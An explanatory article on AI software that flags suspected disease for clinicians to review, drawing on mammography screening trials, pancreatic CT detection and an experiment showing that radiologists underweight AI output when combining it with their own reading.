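# AI that flags findings for a clinician to decide: accountability, and what it costs when the AI detects more than the clinician

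## How AI flagging with a clinician's decision works

In much of medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) software analyses a scan, a tissue slide or a patient's record and marks suspected disease, and a clinician then decides what to do. The mark, or flag, can be a circle on an image, a score or an alert. In flag-and-review, the software only flags, and a clinician, the reviewer, makes every decision. This arrangement is used mostly in radiology. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and Knowable Magazine (2026) put radiology's share at about three-quarters, though not all of those products flag disease.

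When a clinician must agree before anyone acts on an AI's flag, a named person answers for each decision and can stop a false alarm before it reaches the patient. But the clinician can also dismiss a correct flag, and where the software detects disease better than the clinician does, some of the dismissed flags will be for patients who are ill. Breast cancer screening is a good place to start, because screening programmes have tried this arrangement on hundreds of thousands of women and counted what happened at each step.

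### One mammogram, step by step

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in women without symptoms. A radiographer took four X-ray images of each woman, two views of each breast. For half of the women, a program called Transpara then analysed the images. Transpara is a neural network that its makers developed on more than 200,000 earlier examinations. It scores each suspicious region from 1 to 98 and the whole examination from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of all examinations at each level.

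A score becomes a flag only when it passes a threshold that people choose. The MASAI team set the program to show marks only on examinations that scored 8 or higher, and only for regions that scored above 42, because too many marks might distract the readers or increase false alarms. Examinations that scored above 9.8 got an extra label in the radiologists' worklist. The reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* used a different program, which scores images from 0 to 100, and set the threshold at 40 so that the program would clear healthy women as often as the average radiologist does.

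Then a radiologist reads the images. In MASAI, the radiologists could see the examination's score from the start, but they read the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. The flag came later in Germany's PRAIM study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) explains that the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged a high-scoring examination unsuspicious. It showed the suspect region and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

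The radiologist reads the images and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge every examination, and arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The British health service makes double reading mandatory in *Breast screening: guidance for image reading*. Decent evidence supports the practice. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a British analysis of 805,206 women in which double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls and detected more cancers than single reading. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist decide together.

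Submitting the report puts the radiologist's name on the decision. A woman who is recalled may have an ultrasound, extra X-ray views or an MRI scan. If these look suspicious, she may have a biopsy, which settles whether she has cancer. Of every 1,000 women in PRAIM, about 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

People can overrule the software at more than one point on this path, and PRAIM's logs show how often they did. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software, and 3,959 of these women's examinations scored above the alert threshold. The alert appeared for the 2,233 that a radiologist using the software had just passed as clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls, so about half were dismissed at the next stage, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that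 radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, which may overstate the software's benefit a little, since the second reader could have caught some of them without an alert. Only years of follow-up can show how often radiologists were right to reject an alert.

The results were similar in MASAI's most suspicious group, the 490 examinations that the program labelled extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in this group except the obvious false alarms. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301.

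The AI program Transpara sends its marks and scores to the hospital's image archive in a standard format, according to the clearance summary for version 2.1 (FDA, 2024). If the hospital keeps both the program's output and the radiologist's decision, an auditor can compare them later.

### Marks, ratings and the order of the queue

Flagging software comes in several types, and their errors cause different problems. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) separates software that marks a location from software that rates how likely disease is, or names its type or severity. A program that circles a nodule on a lung scan belongs to the first type. If it also gives a probability that the nodule is malignant, it belongs to both, as do many current products, including Transpara. A false mark draws the reader's attention to healthy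 tissue, while a wrong rating changes how worrying a real lump looks, which is harder to notice.

Other software only reorders the worklist. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes programs that alert clinicians to an urgent scan in the queue. They don't mark the location of a finding or remove any cases, so a clinician still reads every scan. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for patients with a blood clot in the lung. A false alert makes other patients wait longer because their scans move down the list, and FDA names this among the risks.

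The word "triage" causes some confusion because it refers to different arrangements. FDA's 2022 guidance uses "computer-triage" for software that declares some scans normal so that no clinician needs to read them, unlike flag-and-review. In the MASAI trial, triage meant that examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Radiologists made every recall decision, but the software alone determined how many of them read each woman's images.

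### Approving and supervising

"Human oversight" can mean that a clinician approves every output, judging each case before anything happens to the patient. It can also mean that the software's output takes effect by default while a clinician supervises, monitoring results in bulk and stepping in when something looks wrong or the software passes a case on. The 2026 review places current systems on a range from a physician in the loop to highly autonomous software with little direct oversight.

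In practice the two jobs can overlap. PRAIM's software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists still read every one. They found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group, so their reading mattered. But the median time they spent on a tagged examination was 16 seconds, against 30 seconds for an untagged one and 99 seconds for one with an alert. Easy images are quick to read anyway, but 16 seconds is not long for a judgement that is supposed to be independent. Requiring a clinician to approve each result does not guarantee how much thought goes into the approval.

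### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader, program or pathway detects. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. Measuring either requires a reference standard, which is the evidence a study accepts for who had the disease. This is usually a biopsy for a detected cancer, and follow-up over time for a woman whom the radiologists cleared. An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening result and before the next round. Screening programmes count interval cancers to find out what they missed.

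Neither measure tells a radiologist how far to trust a flag. For that one needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Take 10,000 women, 70 of whom have breast cancer, and a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

- Of the 70 women with cancer, the program flags 63 and misses 7.
- Of the 9,930 women without cancer, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 497.
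- That makes 560 flags, of which 63 are right: a positive predictive value of about 11%.

If a program flags 90% of women with cancer and clears 95% of healthy women, eight out of nine of its flags are wrong. This happens even when the program is working properly, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 142 to 1. The 5% of healthy women it flags by mistake far outnumber the women with cancer it flags correctly.

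With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer cancers but raises more false flags. FDA's summary for Transpara 2.1 gives the program's sensitivity on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms at three settings. The results below apply those figures to the same 10,000 women.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
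| 97% | 80.8% | 57 | 13 | 298 | 16% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 67 | 3 | 1,986 | 3% |
| 70% | 97.4% | 68 | 2 | 2,979 | 2% |

Each additional cancer found brings more false flags than the last. Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one finds ten more cancers, with about 170 extra false flags for each. Moving to the loosest finds one or two more, with well over 600 for each. The right setting depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false flag, and on who has to deal with the flags. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and work out which ones are true.

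AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It measures how well the scores rank diseased patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). Transpara's AUC of 0.960 means that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it 96% of the time. AUC is useful for comparing programs, but it does not determine how many false flags a radiologist must review.

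Test results can mislead in the same way. Manufacturers include many cancers in their test sets to measure sensitivity precisely. In Transpara's set, 750 of the 5,730 two-dimensional examinations, about one in eight, were cancer cases. At the strictest setting, roughly 80% of the program's flags would be right in such a set, compared with 16% in the screening population above.

Double reading by radiologists without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% in MASAI's control group (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). At those rates, radiologists would find about 52 cancers among the 10,000 women and recall about 149 healthy women. The program in the worked example flags 11 more cancers and nearly 350 more healthy women.

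A radiologist who acts on every flag recalls 560 women, while one who acts only on findings that already looked suspicious spends more time reading and gains nothing from the software. The software helps only if the radiologist can pick out, from among hundreds of false flags, a good part of the true ones that double reading would have missed. The image alone is often not enough to do this. In April 2026, FDA refused to exempt several types of flagging software from its review. As Carey (2026) reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency noted that a physician reading a screening mammogram cannot definitively tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy. Some disease leaves no sign that a clinician can see, which makes flags even harder to judge.

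### Early history: computer-aided detection

Before today's neural networks, computer-aided detection programs flagged findings on mammograms by searching for image features that engineers had designed by hand. The FDA approved the first such program for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for the use of these programs by 2002, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were using them on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

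The programs placed many marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* (2003) tested one on 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. The program placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists detected cancer in 42% of their readings of the cancer cases instead of 32%, but they recalled 24% of the healthy cases instead of 17%. At that rate of marking, a screening radiologist would find cancer in fewer than one in a hundred marked cases, even if the program marked every cancer.

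The large US studies of everyday practice found little benefit. Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that radiologists read less accurately overall with the software, and their second study, published in 2011, found that it raised recalls without raising sensitivity. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients also found no improvement. However, a large British trial found that one reader with the software did about as well as two readers without it. American radiologists mostly worked alone already, so the software added to their reading without replacing a second reader.

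Later programs learn from the images which features matter, and they mark far less. Even at the most sensitive setting listed in FDA's summary, Transpara flags only 30% of healthy women, whereas the program in the 2003 study marked 82% of healthy cases.

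## What AI detects that clinicians miss or cannot see

Marking fewer healthy women helps only if the software also finds disease that radiologists don't. People who call medical AI "superhuman" can mean three different things. The software may be more accurate than clinicians on average, at a task both can do. It may find things that clinicians overlook but recognise once someone points to them. Or it may use patterns that no clinician can see, even with a mark on the right spot. In flag-and-review, the difference determines whether a reviewer can check a flag by looking at the image again.

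### More accurate on average

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Several of the researchers work at Google. Most of the women had attended screening in 2015 or 2016, so the team could look up who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 were diagnosed before the next screening round (interval cancers), and 789 were found at that next round.

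The software flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, a sensitivity of 54.1%, while the first human reader flagged 7.54, a sensitivity of 43.7%. Both sensitivities look low because the reference standard includes cancers found up to three years later, some of which were not visible on the original images. The software also flagged more women overall, 6.5% compared with the reader's 5.5%. Across the whole group, it flagged about 208 more cancers and about 1,000 more healthy women than the reader did, or about five extra false flags for each extra cancer. The software was also more sensitive than the final decision made after both readers and any arbitration.

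The AI produced fewer false positives than human readers among women attending for the first time, but not overall, so Imperial College London's summary of the research, by Dara O'Hare, is too broad in crediting it with fewer false positives. At first screens, the software flagged 7.1% of women and the first reader flagged 11.8%, and they found roughly equal numbers of cancers. At later screens, the software flagged more women than the readers did. Human readers can compare a returning woman's images with her earlier ones, while Google's software analyses only the current four, so it makes sense that its advantage appears when there are no earlier images.

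Even with a higher average, the software is wrong in some disagreements. Kelly and colleagues also simulated a programme in which the software replaces the second reader. The human and the software together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had found. A reviewer also can't tell from the average whether looking again will settle a particular flag. Some of the extra cancers were probably oversights, and others were so faint that a careful reader would miss them again. Xi and Golden (2026) acknowledge in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that, in a companion study, panels of readers overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer.

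The gap is wider in general diagnosis, where the software works from text. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which runs a language model as a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to stop. In Microsoft's test, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system or a doctor starts with a short case summary. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one. A third program scores the final diagnosis against the known answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

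EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The second set is the fairer comparison because the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send cases like those in the first set to specialists.

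The AI's lead was smaller on real patients' records. Researchers at Beth Israel hospital in Boston gave an OpenAI model the electronic records of emergency patients, with only the information doctors had at the time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model did better overall than two experienced physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians.

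A doctor can check whether a proposed diagnosis explains the symptoms and test results, but can't inspect it directly as a radiologist inspects a lump. Recognising a rare disease once someone has named it is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, so a reviewer who would have solved only a third of these cases alone may still be able to judge many of the answers. But a wrong diagnosis can also fit the findings well, and then the doctor needs another test to find out whether it is right.

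### Visible once someone points to it

Interval cancers are a good test of whether software can find what clinicians overlook, because a radiologist has already cleared each patient's mammogram. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues collected 224 such cases and ran a program from the company Lunit on the three-dimensional mammograms that radiologists had passed as clear. The program located 73 of the cancers, or 32.6%, according to *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America.

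Bahl's team credited the program only when its mark fell on the exact site of the later cancer. In many studies, any flag counts if the woman turns out to have cancer, even if the mark is on the wrong spot or in the wrong breast. The stricter count matters to a reviewer, who will look where the mark is. One of the women was 41 when a radiologist cleared her mammogram. Ten months later she had a lump in her left breast, which was an aggressive invasive cancer. On the earlier images, the program marked the site of the cancer, where the tissue looked pulled out of shape. Radiologists know this sign well, and it is visible in the image once it is outlined.

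The same program flagged about 14% of the healthy women whom radiologists had correctly cleared, so in everyday practice a radiologist would see a mark like this one among many false ones.

For *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), at least three radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reviewed the mammograms of 148 women with interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear result. They sorted the cancers by what the earlier images showed, then ran the AI tool Transpara and counted a score of 8 or more as a flag.

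| What the earlier mammogram showed | Share of the 148 cancers | Share that Transpara flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A visible cancer that the radiologist missed or misread | 17% | 90% |
| Faint signs that a radiologist could reasonably have acted on | 26% | 89% |
| Faint signs, too slight to act on | 22% | 72% |
| Nothing, though the cancer was there (occult) | 24% | 69% |
| Nothing, because the cancer developed later | 6% | about 50% |

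Technical errors account for the remaining 5%. By this count, radiologists could have caught about 43% of the interval cancers from the images they had, and Transpara flagged nine in ten of those. The sorting has a weakness because the radiologists who did it knew each woman had cancer, and that knowledge makes a faint shadow look more meaningful.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening service that tried the same thing during live screening. Two readers judged each woman as usual, and the service then sent the cases that only the software had flagged to a further human review. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker. The extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and required radiologists to look again at 7 to 11% of cases. So radiologists do recognise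 some cancers that two of their colleagues have just passed, but finding each one took very roughly a hundred extra readings.

A reviewer can check this kind of finding by looking, provided that the AI's mark is in the right place, but often it isn't. Among the visible types of interval cancer in the UCLA study, Transpara marked the cancer itself in 35 to 68% of cases, depending on the type. When the mark is in the wrong place, a radiologist can check it properly, see healthy tissue, dismiss the flag and still miss the cancer.

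### Patterns no clinician can see

The UCLA study's results are harder to interpret for occult cancers, which the radiologists could not see on the mammograms even when they knew the diagnosis. Transpara flagged 69% of these mammograms but marked the cancer itself only 22% of the time, according to UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025). Hannah Milch, the study's senior author, counts this among the inaccuracies that need more work.

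The 69% is still too high to dismiss as chance. Transpara's scale puts about a tenth of screening examinations at each level, so a threshold of 8 should flag roughly 30% of all women. The score evidently contains some information about who has an occult cancer, but that information may not come from the tumour. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes cancer more likely and also hides it on a mammogram, so a program that responded to density would flag many women with occult cancers but put its marks almost anywhere. The flags on women whose cancers had not yet developed fit this explanation, although there were only about nine women in that group.

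The evidence is stronger for pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find late. They look for it using CT scans with an injected contrast dye, because without the dye a small tumour is almost the same shade of grey as the healthy pancreas around it. Hospitals take many scans without dye for other reasons, and radiologists don't expect to find early pancreatic cancer on them. Kai Cao and colleagues built a program called PANDA to search these scans (*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 2023).

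PANDA's training shows how software can learn to detect what the experts labelling its data can't see. The data came from 3,208 patients who had been scanned both with and without dye. Experts outlined each tumour on the scan with dye, where it was visible, and a computer aligned the two scans and copied the outline onto the plain one. PANDA could therefore learn from plain scans marked with the tumour's position, without anyone having to see the tumour on them. In a comparison with 33 radiologists reading plain scans, PANDA's sensitivity for the most common pancreatic cancer was 34.1 percentage points above their average, and its specificity was 6.3 points higher. In a further test on 20,530 consecutive hospital patients, it detected 92.9% of pancreatic lesions and cleared 99.9% of patients without one.

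The radiologists did better when they read the scans with PANDA's output, so some of these tumours are visible to someone who knows where to look. Whether a tumour counts as overlooked or invisible depends on the reader as well as the image.

A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA since November 2024 on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the program had analysed more than 180,000 scans there and helped doctors find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. It is unusual to find more than half of pancreatic cancers early. Without a comparison group, however, the hospital can't tell how many of these patients would have been diagnosed anyway or whether using PANDA will help them live longer.

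Two older findings leave little doubt that medical images contain information clinicians can't see. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. It could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97, which eye doctors had no way of doing. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays alone, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as body size, bone density and differences in disease, and none accounted for the result. The networks still did well on images the researchers had degraded until a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

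No second look could confirm either result. Researchers could trust them only because the patients' records contained the answer.

### When experts supply the right answers

Many studies have no such record and use a panel of experts as the reference standard. This works well for testing whether software is as good as experts, but it can't show that software is better, because the study counts every disagreement with the panel as an error by the software.

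Suppose ten patients in a study have cancer. The panel sees seven of the cancers, and the software flags those seven and two of the other three. If the panel's opinion counts as the truth, the panel is perfect by definition, and the software has found all seven cancers and raised two false alarms. If the researchers instead do biopsies or wait for the cancers to grow, those two flags count as correct, and the software has found nine of the ten cancers while the panel has found seven.

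Something similar happens in Kelly and colleagues' data. If only the cancers that screening found at the time count, the software's sensitivity is 91.3%, while the human readers' final decision must score 100%, because a cancer counts only if they caught it. The software would therefore seem worse than the readers, and about 280 of its correct flags, on women whose cancers came to light later, would count as false alarms. With 39 months of follow-up, the software's sensitivity falls to 54.1%, but it is higher than the readers'.

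If software is trained on labels that record what radiologists saw, it is rewarded for repeating their oversights. Labels from biopsies, later diagnoses or, as with PANDA, a better scan let it learn things the radiologists didn't know.

These better standards also have gaps. Patients have a biopsy only if somebody already suspects disease, so biopsies alone can't establish whether the flags that reviewers dismissed were correct. Follow-up covers everyone, but it takes years, and a cancer that appears two years after a scan may not have existed at the time, so a flag on that scan could be lucky. The position of the mark helps distinguish luck from detection. Among the interval cancers that Google's software flagged, it picked the correct breast 88% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, and the precise lesion 58% of the time. Most of those flags were evidently a response to something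 real in the image.

### Testing instead of looking

When a flag depends on a pattern that nobody can see, a second look at the same image adds no information, because the reviewer will see nothing whether or not the patient has the disease. A reviewer who acts only on visible findings will dismiss every such flag, including the correct ones, so these flags will not benefit patients. UCLA Health lists how to handle them among the questions that larger studies still have to answer.

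When a clinician can't see what the AI flagged, a different kind of test can help show whether it is there. For a suspicious plain CT scan, a doctor could use a CT scan with dye, an MRI scan, or an ultrasound probe that goes into the stomach and can also take a tissue sample. Similarly, an ultrasound of the heart can confirm an alert from a heart tracing.

The reviewer must instead decide whether the chance of disease is high enough to justify the test. Suppose that 13 in every 100,000 people have pancreatic cancer, and that a program detects 93% of the cancers and clears 99.9% of everyone else. For every 100,000 people, it will flag about 12 with cancer and 100 without, so about one flag in nine is right. Scanning everyone it flags makes sense if finding one cancer early is worth more than the cost and harm of about eight unnecessary scans. That seems an easy choice for a scan with dye,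 which takes minutes and seldom does serious harm. It would be much harder if the only way to check for cancer were an operation on the pancreas.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim et al., 2024) describes a Swedish trial that used software to select about 7% of women from those whose mammograms radiologists had just cleared. The software's score combined faint signs of cancer with the woman's underlying risk and the likelihood that her breast tissue was hiding a tumour. Radiologists could not have confirmed these flags by eye, and the trial did not require them to. Of the 559 women who had an MRI scan, 36 had cancer, or about one in 16, which is a very high rate for women with a clear mammogram.

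This also suggests a better use for the flags on occult cancers in the UCLA study. The marks missed the tumour four times out of five, so they are a poor guide for placing a biopsy needle. A flag may still be a good reason for an MRI scan, which examines both breasts and doesn't depend on where the mark is.

Confirmatory tests miss some tumours that are too small to show, so a negative result doesn't always prove the flag wrong. They also find harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. Scanner time is scarce, so a programme that sends thousands of healthy people for MRI scans delays patients who have symptoms.

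### The shortcut objection

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of patterns that clinicians cannot see, because software learns whatever separates diseased from healthy patients in its training data, and that may have nothing to do with disease. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% from the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, so it could do well partly by recognising the hospital. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third.

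When a flag is meant to mark a visible lump, a reviewer can notice if the software has marked a metal clip or a label in the corner of the image instead. The reviewer can't make this check when the pattern is invisible. This is more worrying because Gichoya and colleagues found that software can detect race from medical images. If one group of patients has had less access to diagnosis, the training data will contain fewer confirmed cases among them, and such software may learn to flag them less often. A radiologist could not notice this by looking at the images.

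Some patterns that clinicians cannot see are real findings rather than shortcuts, and the two can be distinguished using evidence other than the image.

Researchers can check whether an AI's marks fall on the tumours that surgeons later find. PANDA outlines the lesion it suspects, and Google's software found the exact site of more than half of the interval cancers it flagged. A program that only recognised which hospital a scan came from could not do this. When Transpara flags an occult cancer, its marks mostly miss the tumour, so these flags are weak evidence that it detects hidden tumours, even if they are useful for choosing whom to scan.

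Researchers can also run the software at hospitals that supplied none of its training data and use an independent test to count how many flagged patients have the disease. If the software relies on a shortcut that has no connection with the disease, the test will confirm few cases. A shortcut that happens to track the disease at a particular hospital is harder to expose, because it works there until something changes.

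Even software that has passed such checks can react to changes that have nothing to do with the patient. In Kelly and colleagues' stored images, Google's software flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older model of scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. The team later ran the software silently at two London services, with a threshold based on the older images. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They could see the problem in the totals within about two weeks, but a reviewer judging one mammogram at a time would have had little chance of working out why there were so many flags.

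## How clinicians combine a flag with their own reading

A reviewer who sees a flag has both the software's output and their own reading of the image. Using both well should work better than using either alone, because each contains information the other lacks. The most detailed evidence on how clinicians combine the two comes from an experiment that measured how far radiologists changed their minds when they saw an AI's output and compared that with how far they should have.

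### An experiment with 227 radiologists

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were on staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before.

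The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that academic researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several findings, such as an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. The team had radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the probabilities and the history.

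For each finding, radiologists used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider shows what they believe, and the recommendation shows how sure they need to be before they act.

Ideally, the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without the AI, but then they might remember it. The team dealt with this by running three designs:

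- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists each read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Memory of earlier sessions doesn't seem to have biased the results. In the design with two-week gaps, radiologists' assessments moved towards an AI output they could see, but not towards one they had seen in the previous session.

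Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a short test. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust can't explain much of how they used it.

Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, provided the reference standard. They read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the panel, so the AI gets no credit for detecting anything the panel missed. The main results cover airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, a broad category for problems of the heart and the middle of the chest.

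### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

On its own, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its output with a radiologist's own probability in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88. But the AI's lead depended on who supplied the correct answers. When the team used the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment instead of the panel's, the AI beat only 43 to 48% of the radiologists.

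When the radiologists could see the AI's output, their probabilities were on average 18.3% closer to it, but no more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, so a radiologist who says 20% for a patient without the finding is off by 20 points. The average error was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone. Adding the AI's output increased it by 0.3 points, too small a change to distinguish from no effect.

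Clinical history reduced the average error by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. The panel had also read the histories, which may account for part of this gain. The result still suggests that radiologists can use information that image-only software doesn't have.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the AI result. The radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. They also took about 4% longer to read with the AI.

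The radiologists moved towards a better source of information without improving on average, because their gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, their errors shrank. When the probability was in the middle, their errors grew and they made more wrong treatment decisions. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they would otherwise have been unsure, and less accurate when they would otherwise have been confident that the finding was absent.

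Very few X-rays in the experiment got an AI probability of disease above 80%, so it provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to high probabilities. This limitation matters for flag-and-review because flags are most useful in those cases.

An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information, since they could always ignore it. So the radiologists must have made some mistake in combining the AI's output with their own reading.

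### How much the AI's output should count

The ideal way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a flag is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the software produces that flag for patients with the disease as for patients without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it.

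In the earlier mammography example, the program's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%). Multiplying the starting odds of 70 to 9,930 by 18 gives odds of about 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%, as before. A reviewer who has already looked at the image can do the same calculation, starting from their own estimate of the probability instead of the average for all women.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and then each piece of evidence can have its own weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists with a formula of this kind, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

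log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log odds from one's own reading

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the AI's output, b is the weight the radiologist gives that output, and d is the weight they give their own judgement. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which is automation neglect. If b is larger than d, they give it too much, which is automation bias. The AI and the radiologist may be responding to the same thing in the image, so an ideal reasoner's likelihood ratio covers only what the AI's output adds to what the radiologist already knows.

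To estimate the weights, the team used the two designs in which the same radiologist judged the same X-ray with and without the AI. The reading without the AI gave the radiologist's own odds, and the reading with it gave the posterior odds. The team calculated the likelihood ratios from how often the panel found disease at each level of AI output. The team then fitted one version of the formula in which radiologists ignore overlap and two in which they allow for it. The first fitted much better than the other two, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

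Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of disease, then sees an AI output with a likelihood ratio of 20. For simplicity, assume the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with the radiologist's.

- **Ideal weights:** the odds go from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9, which is a probability of 69%.
- **Estimated weights:** the likelihood ratio of 20 counts as only 20 to the power 0.26, or about 2.2. The radiologist's own odds of 0.11 become 0.14, because d is slightly below 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.32, or a probability of 24%.

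Whether this changes the patient's care depends on how sure the radiologist needs to be before acting. By comparing the sliders with the treatment recommendations, the team estimated that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with those priorities should act when the probability of disease is above one third. One who puts it at 24% therefore dismisses the flag, even though 69% of such patients have the disease.

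An ideal reasoner who started at 10% would act on any flag with a likelihood ratio above 4.5, but someone using the estimated weights would need a ratio of nearly 120.

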